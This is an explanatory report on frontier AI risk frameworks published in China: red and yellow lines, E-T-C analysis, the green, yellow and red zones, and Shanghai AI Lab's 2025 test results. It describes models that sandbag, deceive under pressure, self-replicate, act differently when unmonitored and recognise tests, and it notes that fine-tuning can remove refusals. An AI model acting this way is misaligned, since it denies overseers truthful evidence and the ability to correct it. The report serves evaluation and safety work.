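# Frontier AI risk management frameworks published in China

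## What is a frontier risk framework, and which ones exist in China?

A frontier risk framework describes how an AI developer will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. "Frontier" refers to models at or near the current limit of what AI can do, and "severe" to harm on the scale of a biological attack or critical infrastructure failure. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI published the first such frameworks in 2023. In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, followed with the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (Framework 1.0) in July 2025 and a second version (Framework 2.0) in July 2026. Concordia AI and the developer Zhipu wrote a companion for downloadable models in November 2026. A month later, the developer DeepSeek published a policy on when it would withhold a model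 from download.

### From a risk to a decision

A frontier risk framework names a risk, sets the level of capability at which that risk becomes serious, explains how the developer will test for it, and states what the developer will do if a model reaches that level. One example is OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons, reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous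 new threat, or could itself complete the engineering of one without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards at that level during development too, whether or not it plans a release.

Reaching a threshold therefore does not automatically stop a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes two limits that apply in sequence. The first is an "enabling capability threshold", an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without extra protection. If a model crosses it, the developer must add safeguards. The second limit applies to the model with those safeguards in place, and the release has to wait only if the model exceeds this limit too. The Chinese frameworks have a comparable sequence. A yellow line is an early-warning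 indicator that calls for stronger safeguards, and a red line marks an outcome that the developer must treat as unacceptable.

A developer can assess a model against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with 2021, or assess its marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer with a fixed baseline may fall behind competitors who take less care, while the moving baseline used for marginal risk invites "risk creep", in which every release looks harmless compared with the previous one but the total risk keeps rising. This distinction matters for the Chinese documents because DeepSeek sorts its models by comparing them with existing ones.

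The thresholds are also less exact than they sound. Nuclear engineers can often use records of past failures to estimate how likely a component is to fail. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that AI developers have little comparable data and that most of their risk estimates are qualitative. Two competent teams could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful" help.

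### Where the idea came from

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own protocols, and four more joined later.

By METR's count, twelve companies have done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The list dates from December 2025 and was unchanged in a copy from June 2026. It includes companies from South Korea (Naver), the United Arab Emirates (G42) and Canada (Cohere), but none from China.

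Framework 1.0 was missing from METR's list in June 2026, although it had been public for most of a year. It is unlikely to have been left out for lack of substance, because the entry requirements are not especially strict. All twelve listed policies include deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but METR finds capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. METR does not explain the omission, but it is possibly because METR counts protocols that leading AI companies adopt for their own models, whereas Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote a recommendation for others. DeepSeek's policy came out half a year too late for that version of the list. The gap most likely reflects a lack of commitments by individual Chinese companies up to mid-2026, and is poor evidence that nobody in China was working on the problem.

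Some of that work drew directly on the American model. Shanghai AI Lab bases its safety research on the "AI-45° Law", the principle that capability and safety should advance together, as its first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), explains. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which set out the principle, already contains the yellow line and presents it as an extension of existing schemes such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies. Basic testing would be enough below the line, but developers would have to provide more rigorous assurance above it.

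### Open weights, red-teaming and system cards

Most Western frameworks were developed around closed models, whereas the leading Chinese developers release the weights of many of their models for free. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The developer can therefore filter requests, watch for abuse, block accounts or withdraw the model.

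Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from Concordia AI and Zhipu, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, because developers usually keep back the training data and the training process. It also stresses that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them once others have copied them. Nor can the company rely on the model's trained refusals, which a user can undo by training the model further on a small number of harmful examples.

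The Western policies are an awkward fit for open-weight models. Eleven of the twelve on METR's list include measures to protect the weights from theft, which still matter before release but do nothing once the developer has published the weights. Tse and colleagues do not conclude that developers should stop publishing. Open weights permit outside scrutiny and research that needs direct access to a model's internals, and they let hospitals or security teams keep sensitive data on their own premises. Tse and colleagues instead see a difficulty in applying a threshold when most of the usual safeguards disappear on release.

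Evidence on whether a model has reached a threshold comes partly from red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model do something harmful. Testers of a closed model usually work through the same interface as its users. Testers who have the weights can also retrain the model, as a real attacker would. Both kinds of testing can underestimate a model's abilities, because a model that fails a dangerous task may succeed with better instructions or tools. METR calls the effort to bring out a model's full ability "capability elicitation" and finds a commitment to it in seven of the twelve policies.

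Developers report such results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a release and describes the model, the tests and the remaining risks. Outsiders have few other ways to check whether a company followed its own framework. Tse and colleagues want developers to also disclose in this document whether a model reasons at length before it answers, whether safety monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains despite the monitoring.

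### Who the organisations are

Shanghai AI Lab is a research institute with close ties to the official standards system. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs an AI standards group whose vice-chairs come from bodies such as the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

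Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise for AI safety and governance. Its founder and chief executive, according to the news site Sixth Tone, is Brian Tse, the first-listed contributor to the open-weight framework. Concordia AI co-writes frameworks and also tests models built by others. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduced its monitoring platform, which began by tracking models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily correct or stop it.

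Zhipu, now called Z.AI, is a Beijing company that grew out of research at Tsinghua University and develops the GLM models. It has a commercial and public stake in openness. Popa (2026), in *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*, reports that the founder, Tang Jie, believes AI security comes from openness, not barriers. Tang said this as Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models.

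Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts how R1, a model from the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek, startled global investors with its capability and efficiency. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. In an earlier explanation of its training methods, DeepSeek said it publicly released all its model weights under the MIT License, which allows almost any use. A policy that sets conditions for withholding weights qualifies that promise.

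### The documents, July 2025 to December 2026

Besides frameworks, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI have published reports that test existing models for severe risks. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced several of them during 2026. An earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #24*, covered a proposal from the World Internet Conference, an annual gathering in China, for a framework centred on the United Nations. The state has its own document, the AI Safety Governance Framework of the cybersecurity standards committee TC260. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) outlines DeepSeek's policy.

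| Date | Document | Author | Type | Addressed to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI | Recommendation | Developers of frontier models | Chen and colleagues |
| 22 July 2025 | *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | Shanghai AI Lab | Test report | Researchers and developers | Chen and colleagues |
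| 2025, third quarter | First Frontier AI Risk Monitoring report | Concordia AI | Test report | Policymakers and researchers | *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* |
| November 2025 | Proposal for a UN-centred frontier risk framework | World Internet Conference, AI safety programme | Recommendation | International bodies, above all the UN | Concordia AI |
| 29 May 2026 | Monitoring report for the first quarter of 2026 | Concordia AI | Test report | Policymakers and researchers | Concordia AI |
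| July 2026 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | Shanghai AI Lab, Concordia AI | Recommendation | Developers of frontier models | Tse and colleagues |
| 12 August 2026 | Monitoring update, after the launch of platform version 2.0 | Concordia AI | Test report | Policymakers and researchers | Concordia AI |
| 14 September 2026 | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260 | Recommendation by a state body | Model providers and open-source communities, among others | Tse and colleagues |
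| November 2026 | Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework | Concordia AI, Zhipu | Recommendation | Open-weight developers, hosting platforms and downstream users | Tse and colleagues |
| December 2026 | Risk-management framework for model releases | DeepSeek | Company policy | DeepSeek itself | TechNode |

Shanghai AI Lab has published one further test report, which AI45Lab's *Publications* lists without a date as Safety Report F1.5.

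Only the last row is a company's policy for its own models. Zhipu staff helped write the open-weight framework, but it gives advice for developers in general and contains no commitment by Zhipu about the next GLM model. Separately from these frameworks, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) recorded joint safety commitments by Chinese companies by early 2025.

### How these documents differ from content-safety rules

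China also regulates what AI services may offer the public, but those rules have a different purpose. For example, the ban on AI partners for minors, reported in Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, protects the people using the service. Frontier frameworks, by contrast, mainly address harm to people who may never have used the model, such as the victims of a weapon built with its help.

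The Frontier Model Forum reserves these frameworks for risks that meet four conditions. The model must add to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. The harm must be very large, with many casualties or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. There must be a credible way for it to happen, even if it is unlikely, and it must have the potential to be sudden or irreversible. An insulting or politically forbidden answer from a chatbot meets none of these conditions, though regulators may take it seriously.

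Content safety and frontier risk therefore require different tests. A content safety inspector can question the finished service and check whether it refuses forbidden requests. Under a frontier framework, a refusal is weak evidence of safety, because the developer needs to know what the model could do if somebody removed the refusal. A chatbot could pass every content check and still contain dangerous knowledge of biology, while a weak model with no filters may produce offensive text without giving anyone a new means of mass harm.

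In practice, the border is less clear. Among the Western policies on METR's list, Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which most developers handle elsewhere. In China, TC260's priorities for 2026 list the safety of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) alongside human-like chat services and the protection of personal data. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* calls the original 2024 version of the same committee's state framework a governance "toolbox", with no new binding law. Manipulation is the clearest example of a risk that falls on both sides of the border. A single deceptive message is an ordinary content problem, but Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI set a red line for large-scale persuasion and manipulation, where the harm comes from how many people a model can reach and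 how effectively it can influence them.

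## How does the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework set its limits?

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI set their limits by starting from a harm that a developer must not allow. They then work backwards to the situations in which a model could help cause that harm, and ask the developer to test for the abilities those situations require. The process has six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Tse and colleagues adopted the same sequence for the open-weight framework and, in doing so, described much of how Framework 2.0 works.

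Many of the steps in Framework 2.0 depend on the developer keeping control of the model after release, so the framework works best where the developer hosts the model itself.

### The AI-45° Law

The limits are based on Shanghai AI Lab's AI-45° Law, a principle named after the 45-degree line on a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. A developer that improves both at the same pace moves along this line, but falls below it if its models become more capable without becoming safer.

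The law is hard to apply literally. An angle of 45 degrees means something only if both axes use the same unit, and nobody has established what fall in the number of dangerous answers equals a ten-point gain on a programming test. A developer cannot decide from the law alone whether to release a particular model, so the framework relies on red and yellow lines for that.

*Towards AI-45° Law* acknowledges that drawing the lines is difficult because researchers would first need a scientific consensus on the nature of AI risks and on where the boundaries lie. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI drew theirs without that consensus. Researchers were still some way from it in July 2026, when, according to Tse and colleagues, a United Nations scientific panel called shared and standardised thresholds an urgent need.

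### Identifying the risks

In the first stage, the developer lists the ways its model could cause severe harm. Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI sort these into four categories: misuse, accidents, loss of control, and systemic risks. Misuse covers people using a model to cause harm, while accidents cover harm that nobody intended, for example after an operator's mistake. Systemic risks come from the way many AI systems and people interact, and can arise even if no single model looks dangerous when tested alone.

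Tse and colleagues describe compiling such a list by reviewing the evidence and systematically consulting experts, two methods from the international risk-management standard IEC/ISO 31010. They add that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats threat modelling as one of the best-established methods for general-purpose AI. Threat modelling means working out who might cause a harm and which steps they would have to take. Under the standard, assessors should also consider human and organisational factors. For example, if a model must ask an employee for approval before every risky action, its safety depends on whether that employee still reads the requests carefully at the end of a long shift.

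Shanghai AI Lab limited its July 2025 test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, to dangers that could escalate quickly and do severe harm to society on an unprecedented scale. The report covers seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception and scheming, uncontrolled AI research and development, self-replication, and collusion. The Lab classes collusion, in which several AI agents work together to defraud people, as a systemic risk. The other six areas concern misuse or loss of control, and none concerns accidents.

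### Red lines, yellow lines and E-T-C analysis

The developer then sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early warning. According to Tse and colleagues, these thresholds determine whether the developer may release a model, who gets access to it and which protections it needs.

Shanghai AI Lab has changed its definition of the yellow line. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, it was a level of capability that signaled a system was approaching dangerous territory. By July 2025 the Lab was describing yellow lines as concrete threat scenarios, each with a setting, a culprit and a tool, that could contribute to a red-line outcome. For example, if the outcome is an attack that cuts off a city's electricity, one yellow-line scenario might be a small criminal group using a public chatbot to find a flaw in the grid operator's software and then write code that exploits it.

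E-T-C analysis supplies those elements. The letters stand for deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, and the developer has to consider them together.

The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people use the model. It includes the field of work, the users, the law, the infrastructure that depends on the model and the means of oversight. Tse and colleagues stress that a new environment can change a model's risk considerably even if its capabilities stay the same. A model that drafts letters in an office may become much more dangerous once somebody connects it to a water plant's controls.

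The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever starts the harm. It can be a malicious user, a model with the wrong goals, a tired operator, badly integrated software, or behaviour that emerges only when the model interacts with a complex environment. One capability can therefore appear in several scenarios. For example, the ability to write exploits could lead to harm if a criminal asks for one, or if an agent uses one on its own initiative to finish its task.

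The enabling capability (C) is what the model must be able to do for the scenario to work. The developer assesses this capability as if the model had no additional safeguards, and focuses especially on what Tse and colleagues call bottleneck capabilities, whose presence or absence most directly determines whether the harm can happen. For example, a group trying to make a poison can already look up the names of toxins. If its experiments keep failing and nobody in the group knows why, the bottleneck is the ability to find the mistake, so the developer should test the model for that ability.

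### What the red lines cover

Tse and colleagues adopt Framework 2.0's red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and leave the detailed specifications to that document. These domains all concern misuse or loss of control, so a developer could identify a serious accident risk or systemic risk at the first stage and find no domain-specific red line for it at the second.

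The 2025 test report gives a more practical view of the domains, because Shanghai AI Lab had to turn each one into tasks a model could attempt. The table lists what the Lab looked for, with an assessment of how much a test can establish.

| Domain | What Shanghai AI Lab tests for | What testers can count | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into practice servers to find a hidden text; getting from the analysis of a flaw to a working exploit without help | Hidden texts found, exploits that run | Whether the model would succeed against a defended target that matters |
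| Biological and chemical risk | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge and reasoning; refusing improper requests | Errors found, correct answers, refusals | Whether this help would bring somebody close to a usable weapon |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Causing a significant shift of opinion through dialogue | Opinions before and after | Whether the influence was unfair or against the person's interests, and how it would work on millions of people |
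| Loss of control: self-replication | Installing a complete working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Whether the copy exists and runs | Whether the model would do it unprompted, and whether people could stop it |
| Loss of control: deception | Making statements that contradict its own beliefs; hiding its abilities during a test; secretly pursuing a different objective | Contradictions, unexplained drops in score | What the model "believes" and whether it meant to mislead |

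Self-replication is the easiest of these to measure. The Lab's definition requires the model to transfer its weights, its application code and the software environment it runs in, and testers can check whether all three have arrived and work. Exploits are similarly easy to measure, because testers can check whether the code gives access to the system.

Testers can measure a change of opinion with a questionnaire, but a limit on persuasion is harder to set because good teaching also changes opinions. The test report gives special weight to changes caused by opaque or unfair influence, often against the person's interests, so someone has to decide what counts as fair. The Lab also counts shifts in the opinions that other models express. Models are cheaper to test than people but may not respond as people do.

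The deception tests are the least reliable because two of the definitions depend on intention. A model that fails a task may be hiding its ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or may be bad at the task, and the score is the same in both cases. Testers can vary the instructions and compare the results, but they still have to infer why the results differ.

### Analysis: looking for the yellow lines

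At the third stage, the developer analyzes its model's risks. Tse and colleagues recommend doing this before development, before deployment and continuously after release. The first two analyses inform the decision to deploy, and the monitoring after release helps the developer build its next generation of models safely.

In all of this work, the developer looks for yellow lines, because a red line in the strict sense is an outcome, such as a mass poisoning, and analysis after it has happened comes too late. The developer must still be able to place a model in the red zone before any harm occurs, so the framework also uses "red line" to mean an "intolerable threshold" that a model can cross in a test. In practice, a developer has to read the red line as a forecast that the model could cause the outcome in the planned setting.

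The tests behind such a forecast are becoming harder to trust. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the finding that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A high score on a dangerous task still means that the model can do it, unless it cheated, but a low score may now mean that the model recognized the test and performed below its ability. Such a model can pass the yellow line unnoticed, which is a particular problem for a scheme based on early warning.

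### Evaluation: the three zones

In the fourth stage, the developer uses the analysis to place the model in a green, yellow or red zone, which determines the safeguards and internal approvals the model needs. The table combines the 2025 test report's account with that of Tse and colleagues.

| Zone | Level of risk | What the developer may do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable | Deploy routinely | Standard measures and continuous monitoring |
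| Yellow | Tolerable only with stronger protection | Deploy under control and with authorisation | Identity checks on users; limits on what they can send to and receive from the model through the API; oversight of where and how customers deploy it |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has fallen far enough | Extraordinary measures, including restrictions on development as well as release |

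Tse and colleagues recommend that developers keep trying to reduce a model's risk until it reaches an acceptable level. A model can therefore leave the red zone, but only if its developer shows that the risk has fallen.

A hypothetical cyber example shows how the environment affects the decision. Suppose a developer hosts a model that can find flaws in unfamiliar software and, fairly often, write working exploits for them. The developer has two prospective customers. The zones in this example are also hypothetical and follow from the definitions above.

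The first customer is a bank whose security team wants to attack a sealed copy of the bank's own network. A dozen named employees have access. The model has no internet connection, a person approves each attack, and the bank keeps a full record. The remaining threat sources are a dishonest employee, a mistake in the set-up and unexpected behaviour by the model. None of these could easily lead from a working exploit to the failure of a real system, so the model probably belongs in the green zone in this environment.

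The second customer is a general software platform that wants to offer the model to anybody with an email address and let it send traffic over the internet. The model's skill has not changed, but the threat sources now include criminals in any country, and exploits can reach victims over the internet. This puts the model at least in the yellow zone. The developer would have to check who the users are, block attack requests and restrict the internet connection before supplying the model. If its testers found that an unskilled user could still get past these measures and disable critical infrastructure, the model would be in the red zone, and the developer could not supply it to the platform.

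In the first half of the example, the bank's sealed network and short list of users resemble yellow-zone safeguards, so a careless developer could count them twice. It could treat them first as features of a harmless environment that put the model in the green zone, and then as evidence that the green-zone model has unusually good protection. The definition of enabling capability helps prevent this, because the developer has to judge what the model can do without additional safeguards. The developer can then record which features of the environment the green rating depends on. If the bank later wants to connect the model to its live network, the rating lapses and the developer has to analyse the model again.

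In its 2025 test report, Shanghai AI Lab sorted models into zones for each risk area, largely by capability, without separate ratings for use in a bank and use on a public platform. The lab assigned no zone for collusion, arguing that this risk can't be assessed from the relationship between capability and risk alone. The same objection applies, less strongly, to cyber offence.

### Mitigation: what the safeguards can stop

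At the fifth stage, the developer applies the safeguards required for that zone. Tse and colleagues highlight three of Framework 2.0's yellow-zone safeguards, all of which apply at the point where customers use the model.

Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" (KYC), deter people who want to stay anonymous and allow the developer to trace abuse back to an account. Restrictions on inputs and outputs apply to each conversation. A filter can reject a request for malware or block the answer before it reaches the user. Oversight of deployment covers the customer's whole product, so a developer might notice that a product described as a homework assistant has access to an industrial control system.

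Each of these has gaps, even for hosted models. Tse and colleagues note that some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), which can override its safety training. They add that a developer sees only a narrow part of what its customers do with a model. A filter checking a question about a chemical reaction, for instance, has little information about whether the person asking works in a laboratory or a garage.

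The three safeguards work mainly against human misuse, so they suit some red lines better than others. Checking customers' identities does little about a model that hides its abilities from its developer, and an input filter doesn't help if the dangerous instruction comes from the model itself. Oversight of deployment is more useful against these risks, since a developer can refuse to give a model the permissions it would need to copy itself. For loss of control, though, the red-zone option of suspending development matters most, because a model can cause this kind of harm inside the developer's laboratory before it has any customers.

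Suspension is the strongest measure in the framework and the least specified in these accounts. The 2025 test report calls for suspending "development and/or deployment" until the developer has adequately reduced the risk. A developer that suspends only deployment can keep training a more capable successor, but suspending development may put it months behind its competitors. A sensible reading is that misuse risks mainly require a halt to deployment and loss-of-control risks require a halt to both, but neither account states this as a rule.

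### Governance: who decides

The last stage is the developer's internal governance. According to Tse and colleagues, this section of Framework 2.0 concentrates on risk committees, review boards and lines of accountability. These are meant to ensure that staff carry out the other five stages, keep monitoring the results and adapt the process as threats change.

Governance comes last in the sequence, but the developer needs it from the beginning, because someone has to choose the scenarios, decide how much testing is enough and authorise the deployment of a yellow-zone model. In the cyber example, a sales manager might consider the software platform's identity checks adequate while a security engineer does not. A review board lets the engineer object, and a line of accountability records who overruled whom. How well this works depends on whether the board can delay a launch that management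 wants. So many of the framework's thresholds require judgement that who makes those judgements, and how independent they are, affects the outcome about as much as the wording of the red line.

### From Framework 1.0 to Framework 2.0

The central ideas stayed the same between versions 1.0 and 2.0. Shanghai AI Lab's test report shows that Framework 1.0 already included E-T-C analysis, the two lines and the three zones in July 2025. The open-weight framework takes the red and yellow lines directly from version 2.0. It also uses the same three zones and three dimensions, and Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension for society's resilience. They do not list the changes that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI made between the two versions.

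The wording differs in a few places, but this is weak evidence of a change in policy. The 2025 report treats biological and chemical risks as a single area, while Tse and colleagues list separate red-line specifications for each. The 2025 report requires suspension in the red zone, while Tse and colleagues refer more loosely to "development and deployment restrictions". Version 2.0 could be more permissive. Tse and colleagues could equally be summarizing the same requirement, since they still call for suspending the release of any open-weight model that crosses a red line.

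The open-weight framework from Concordia AI and Zhipu changed which document covers which protections, by replacing those that depend on hosting the model. A developer of open-weight models that reads only the main framework will find that it cannot use most of the yellow-zone measures.

### Can a threat scenario become a test score?

The framework's main weakness is in turning a risk scenario into a test. A developer can describe in a paragraph how a criminal group might use a model to attack a power grid, but it must then choose a task to represent that scenario, set a threshold score, and explain why a model scoring just below it is acceptable.

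Shanghai AI Lab ran into this problem in its own tests. For biological and chemical risks, it had results on hazardous knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and refusals, but still could not rule out that most of the models had reached the yellow zone. It wrote that it would need detailed threat modelling and a deeper assessment before it could claim more, because it lacked a sufficiently detailed account of what a real attacker could do with a model that achieved a given score. The Lab's candour is welcome, but an early-warning indicator does not serve its purpose if a developer cannot use it to determine whether a model has reached the yellow zone.

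*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) draws on practice in other high-risk industries to set out a stricter method. A developer would first state the maximum risk it accepts, as a probability and a severity of harm. It would then pair a key risk indicator, a measurable stand-in for the level of risk, with a key control indicator, a measure of how well the safeguards work. Finally, it would use a risk model to justify the pair by showing why safeguards of that strength keep the remaining risk below the stated maximum.

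In the cyber example, the risk indicator might be that the model completes half of a set of realistic attacks. The control indicator might then require the filters to stop 99 out of 100 attempts by expert testers. Both figures are invented. If the public platform attracts 10,000 hostile requests a month, about 100 will get through. At the bank, where a dozen known employees use the model, there may be no hostile request in a year. The method gives the developer a specific number to debate, and an outsider can check whether the filters reach 99 per cent.

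The same calculation supports the reasoning of Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. The model had the same test score in both settings, but it produced a hundred dangerous answers a month on the platform and perhaps none at the bank. A limit based on capability alone would have to be the same for both customers, so it would either deny the bank a useful tool or let the platform release a dangerous one. E-T-C analysis is meant to avoid this. Tse and colleagues extend the logic in the open-weight framework, where they recommend judging the dimensions together rather than testing each one separately.

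Describing an outcome without setting a score is also practical because benchmarks age quickly. Within a year, every leading model might pass a test chosen in July 2025, or the test's questions might have leaked into the training data. A limit such as "No model may enable an attack that disables critical infrastructure" would still make sense. Other developers also use scenarios, and face the same difficulty in turning them into scores. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* bases its thresholds on how substantially a model would contribute to a threat scenario, and defines its weapons thresholds by the "uplift" a model gives towards one.

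These reasons are good ones for the red line, which has to state what the developer is trying to prevent and should not depend on this year's tests. They are less convincing for the yellow line, which is a warning and is useful only if people can tell, and preferably agree, when a model has reached it. A developer that follows the framework could keep the scenario as the definition of the yellow line and still publish, before testing a model, the tasks and scores that it will treat as evidence of having reached it. Replacing those scores as the benchmarks became outdated would be tedious but feasible. Without published criteria, a developer under commercial pressure can decide what "crossing the line" means after it has seen the results.

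## What did tests against those limits find?

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models against the framework's limits and found that none crossed a red line. It placed every model in the green zone for cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research, and most in the yellow zone for persuasion. It reached no firm conclusion on biological and chemical risks. These results come from the first edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

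In February 2026 the Lab published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which is almost certainly the undated Safety Report F1.5 in the Lab's list of publications. Version 1.5 covers newer models and new tests in five of the seven areas, and it gives scores but no zones.

### The mid-2025 results

The first edition covers models available by 10 July 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Thirteen were open-weight: DeepSeek's V3 and R1, six models from Alibaba, four from Meta and one from the French company Mistral. The five closed models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. The Lab ran some models with and without step-by-step reasoning, which produced 21 sets of results.

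| Area | Task and measure | Zone |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solve hacking puzzles and break into practice servers; share completed | All green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Find errors in laboratory protocols, answer questions on hazardous knowledge, refuse improper requests; share correct, share refused | Most possibly yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change opinions through conversation; size of the shift, share of successful attempts | Most yellow |
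| Deception and scheming | Stay honest under pressure; score lower on instruction; contradictions, drop in score | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Handle harmful requests and label answers as safe or unsafe, with and without monitoring; gap between the two | All green |
| Self-replication | Keep an overloaded online service running; copies launched | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
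| Collusion | Work with other agents to defraud people | None assigned |

The Lab also saw a trend across releases. Newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

Models could behave badly in a test and still be rated green. In the honesty test, the Lab took a model's answers to neutral questions as its beliefs, then pressured it to contradict them. About 83 per cent of the models did so, yet the Lab placed most models in the green zone for deception. To test for sandbagging, it measured each model's normal score on a general-knowledge exam and then instructed the model to score lower. The models that followed instructions best were also best at lowering their scores. This shows that a model can hide its ability when told to, which is less worrying than doing so without being told.

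The persuasion test examined the harm in question more directly because it used human participants. Models talked with them about nine controversial topics, and the Lab measured how far the participants moved towards a position it had chosen in advance. More capable models were generally more persuasive, while weaker models sometimes left people more convinced of their original view.

To test for uncontrolled AI research, the Lab sent harmful requests to each model in a simulated monitored stage and again in an unmonitored one. A model that behaves well only when it is observed would show a gap in behavior between the two stages. Some advanced reasoning models had a moderate gap, but none crossed the yellow line.

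### From a cyber threat to a green rating

The Lab put a number on the yellow line for cyber offence. It began with two ways a model could contribute to an attack. In "uplift", a person with some hacking knowledge uses the model to work faster and more accurately. In "autonomy", the model carries out the attack with very little human help.

The Lab then applied E-T-C analysis. For the environment, it described criminals on anonymous servers, a network of more than 50 hijacked computers, and a state operation with a private stock of unknown software flaws. The threat sources ranged from ordinary attackers who want to automate their work to state-sponsored groups. The enabling capabilities were security knowledge, reasoning, coding and tool use.

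To test for uplift, the Lab used CyBench, a set of 40 puzzles from four professional hacking competitions. Each model had a Linux machine with security tools and internet access, and had to find a hidden text on a target system. It had one run at each puzzle and could submit up to three answers. DeepSeek-R1 solved the most puzzles, 10 of the 40 (25 per cent). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini each solved 9, while the smallest Meta and Alibaba models solved none.

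The Lab converted these results into a safety score by subtracting the share of solved puzzles from 1. DeepSeek-R1 therefore scored 0.75. The Lab set the yellow line at 0.6, so a model would have to solve more than 16 of the 40 puzzles to cross it. No model did, so the Lab placed them all in the green zone.

For autonomy, the Lab built a test, PACEbench, with 15 simulated attacks. Nine involved a single flaw in real software, three involved several computers, one required a chain of break-ins and two placed a firewall in front of the target. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 0.417, which gave it a safety score of 0.583 against a yellow line of 0.5. A few models got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a well-maintained one or completed the chain of break-ins.

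The choice of 0.6 and 0.5 is harder to defend than the arithmetic. The Lab proposed both figures based on results from these same tests, so it set the yellow line after seeing how the models scored. It did not estimate how much more damage an attacker could do with a model that solves 17 puzzles than with one that solves 16. It also called the thresholds a preliminary reference.

Despite the green rating, the Lab wrote in its cyber conclusions that it could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed the yellow lines. It advised developers to strengthen safeguards for any model near those lines. It gave no score for the red line, and wanted tests in realistic simulations of critical infrastructure, with security professionals making the final judgement.

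A model's score could also change a great deal with its settings, without any retraining. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B solved 5 per cent of the CyBench puzzles with reasoning switched off and 17.5 per cent with it on.

### Biology: above the expert score, below a clear verdict

In the first edition, OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both scored higher than human experts on BioLP-Bench, a biological test. It contains 800 cases of laboratory protocols with inserted errors, and the model has to find the mistake that would make the experiment fail. o4-mini scored 45.1 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent for human experts.

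DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9 per cent on ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of similar skills, compared with 79 per cent for experts, but only 20.9 per cent on BioLP-Bench. A developer that used just one of these tests could reach very different conclusions about DeepSeek-R1 depending on which it chose.

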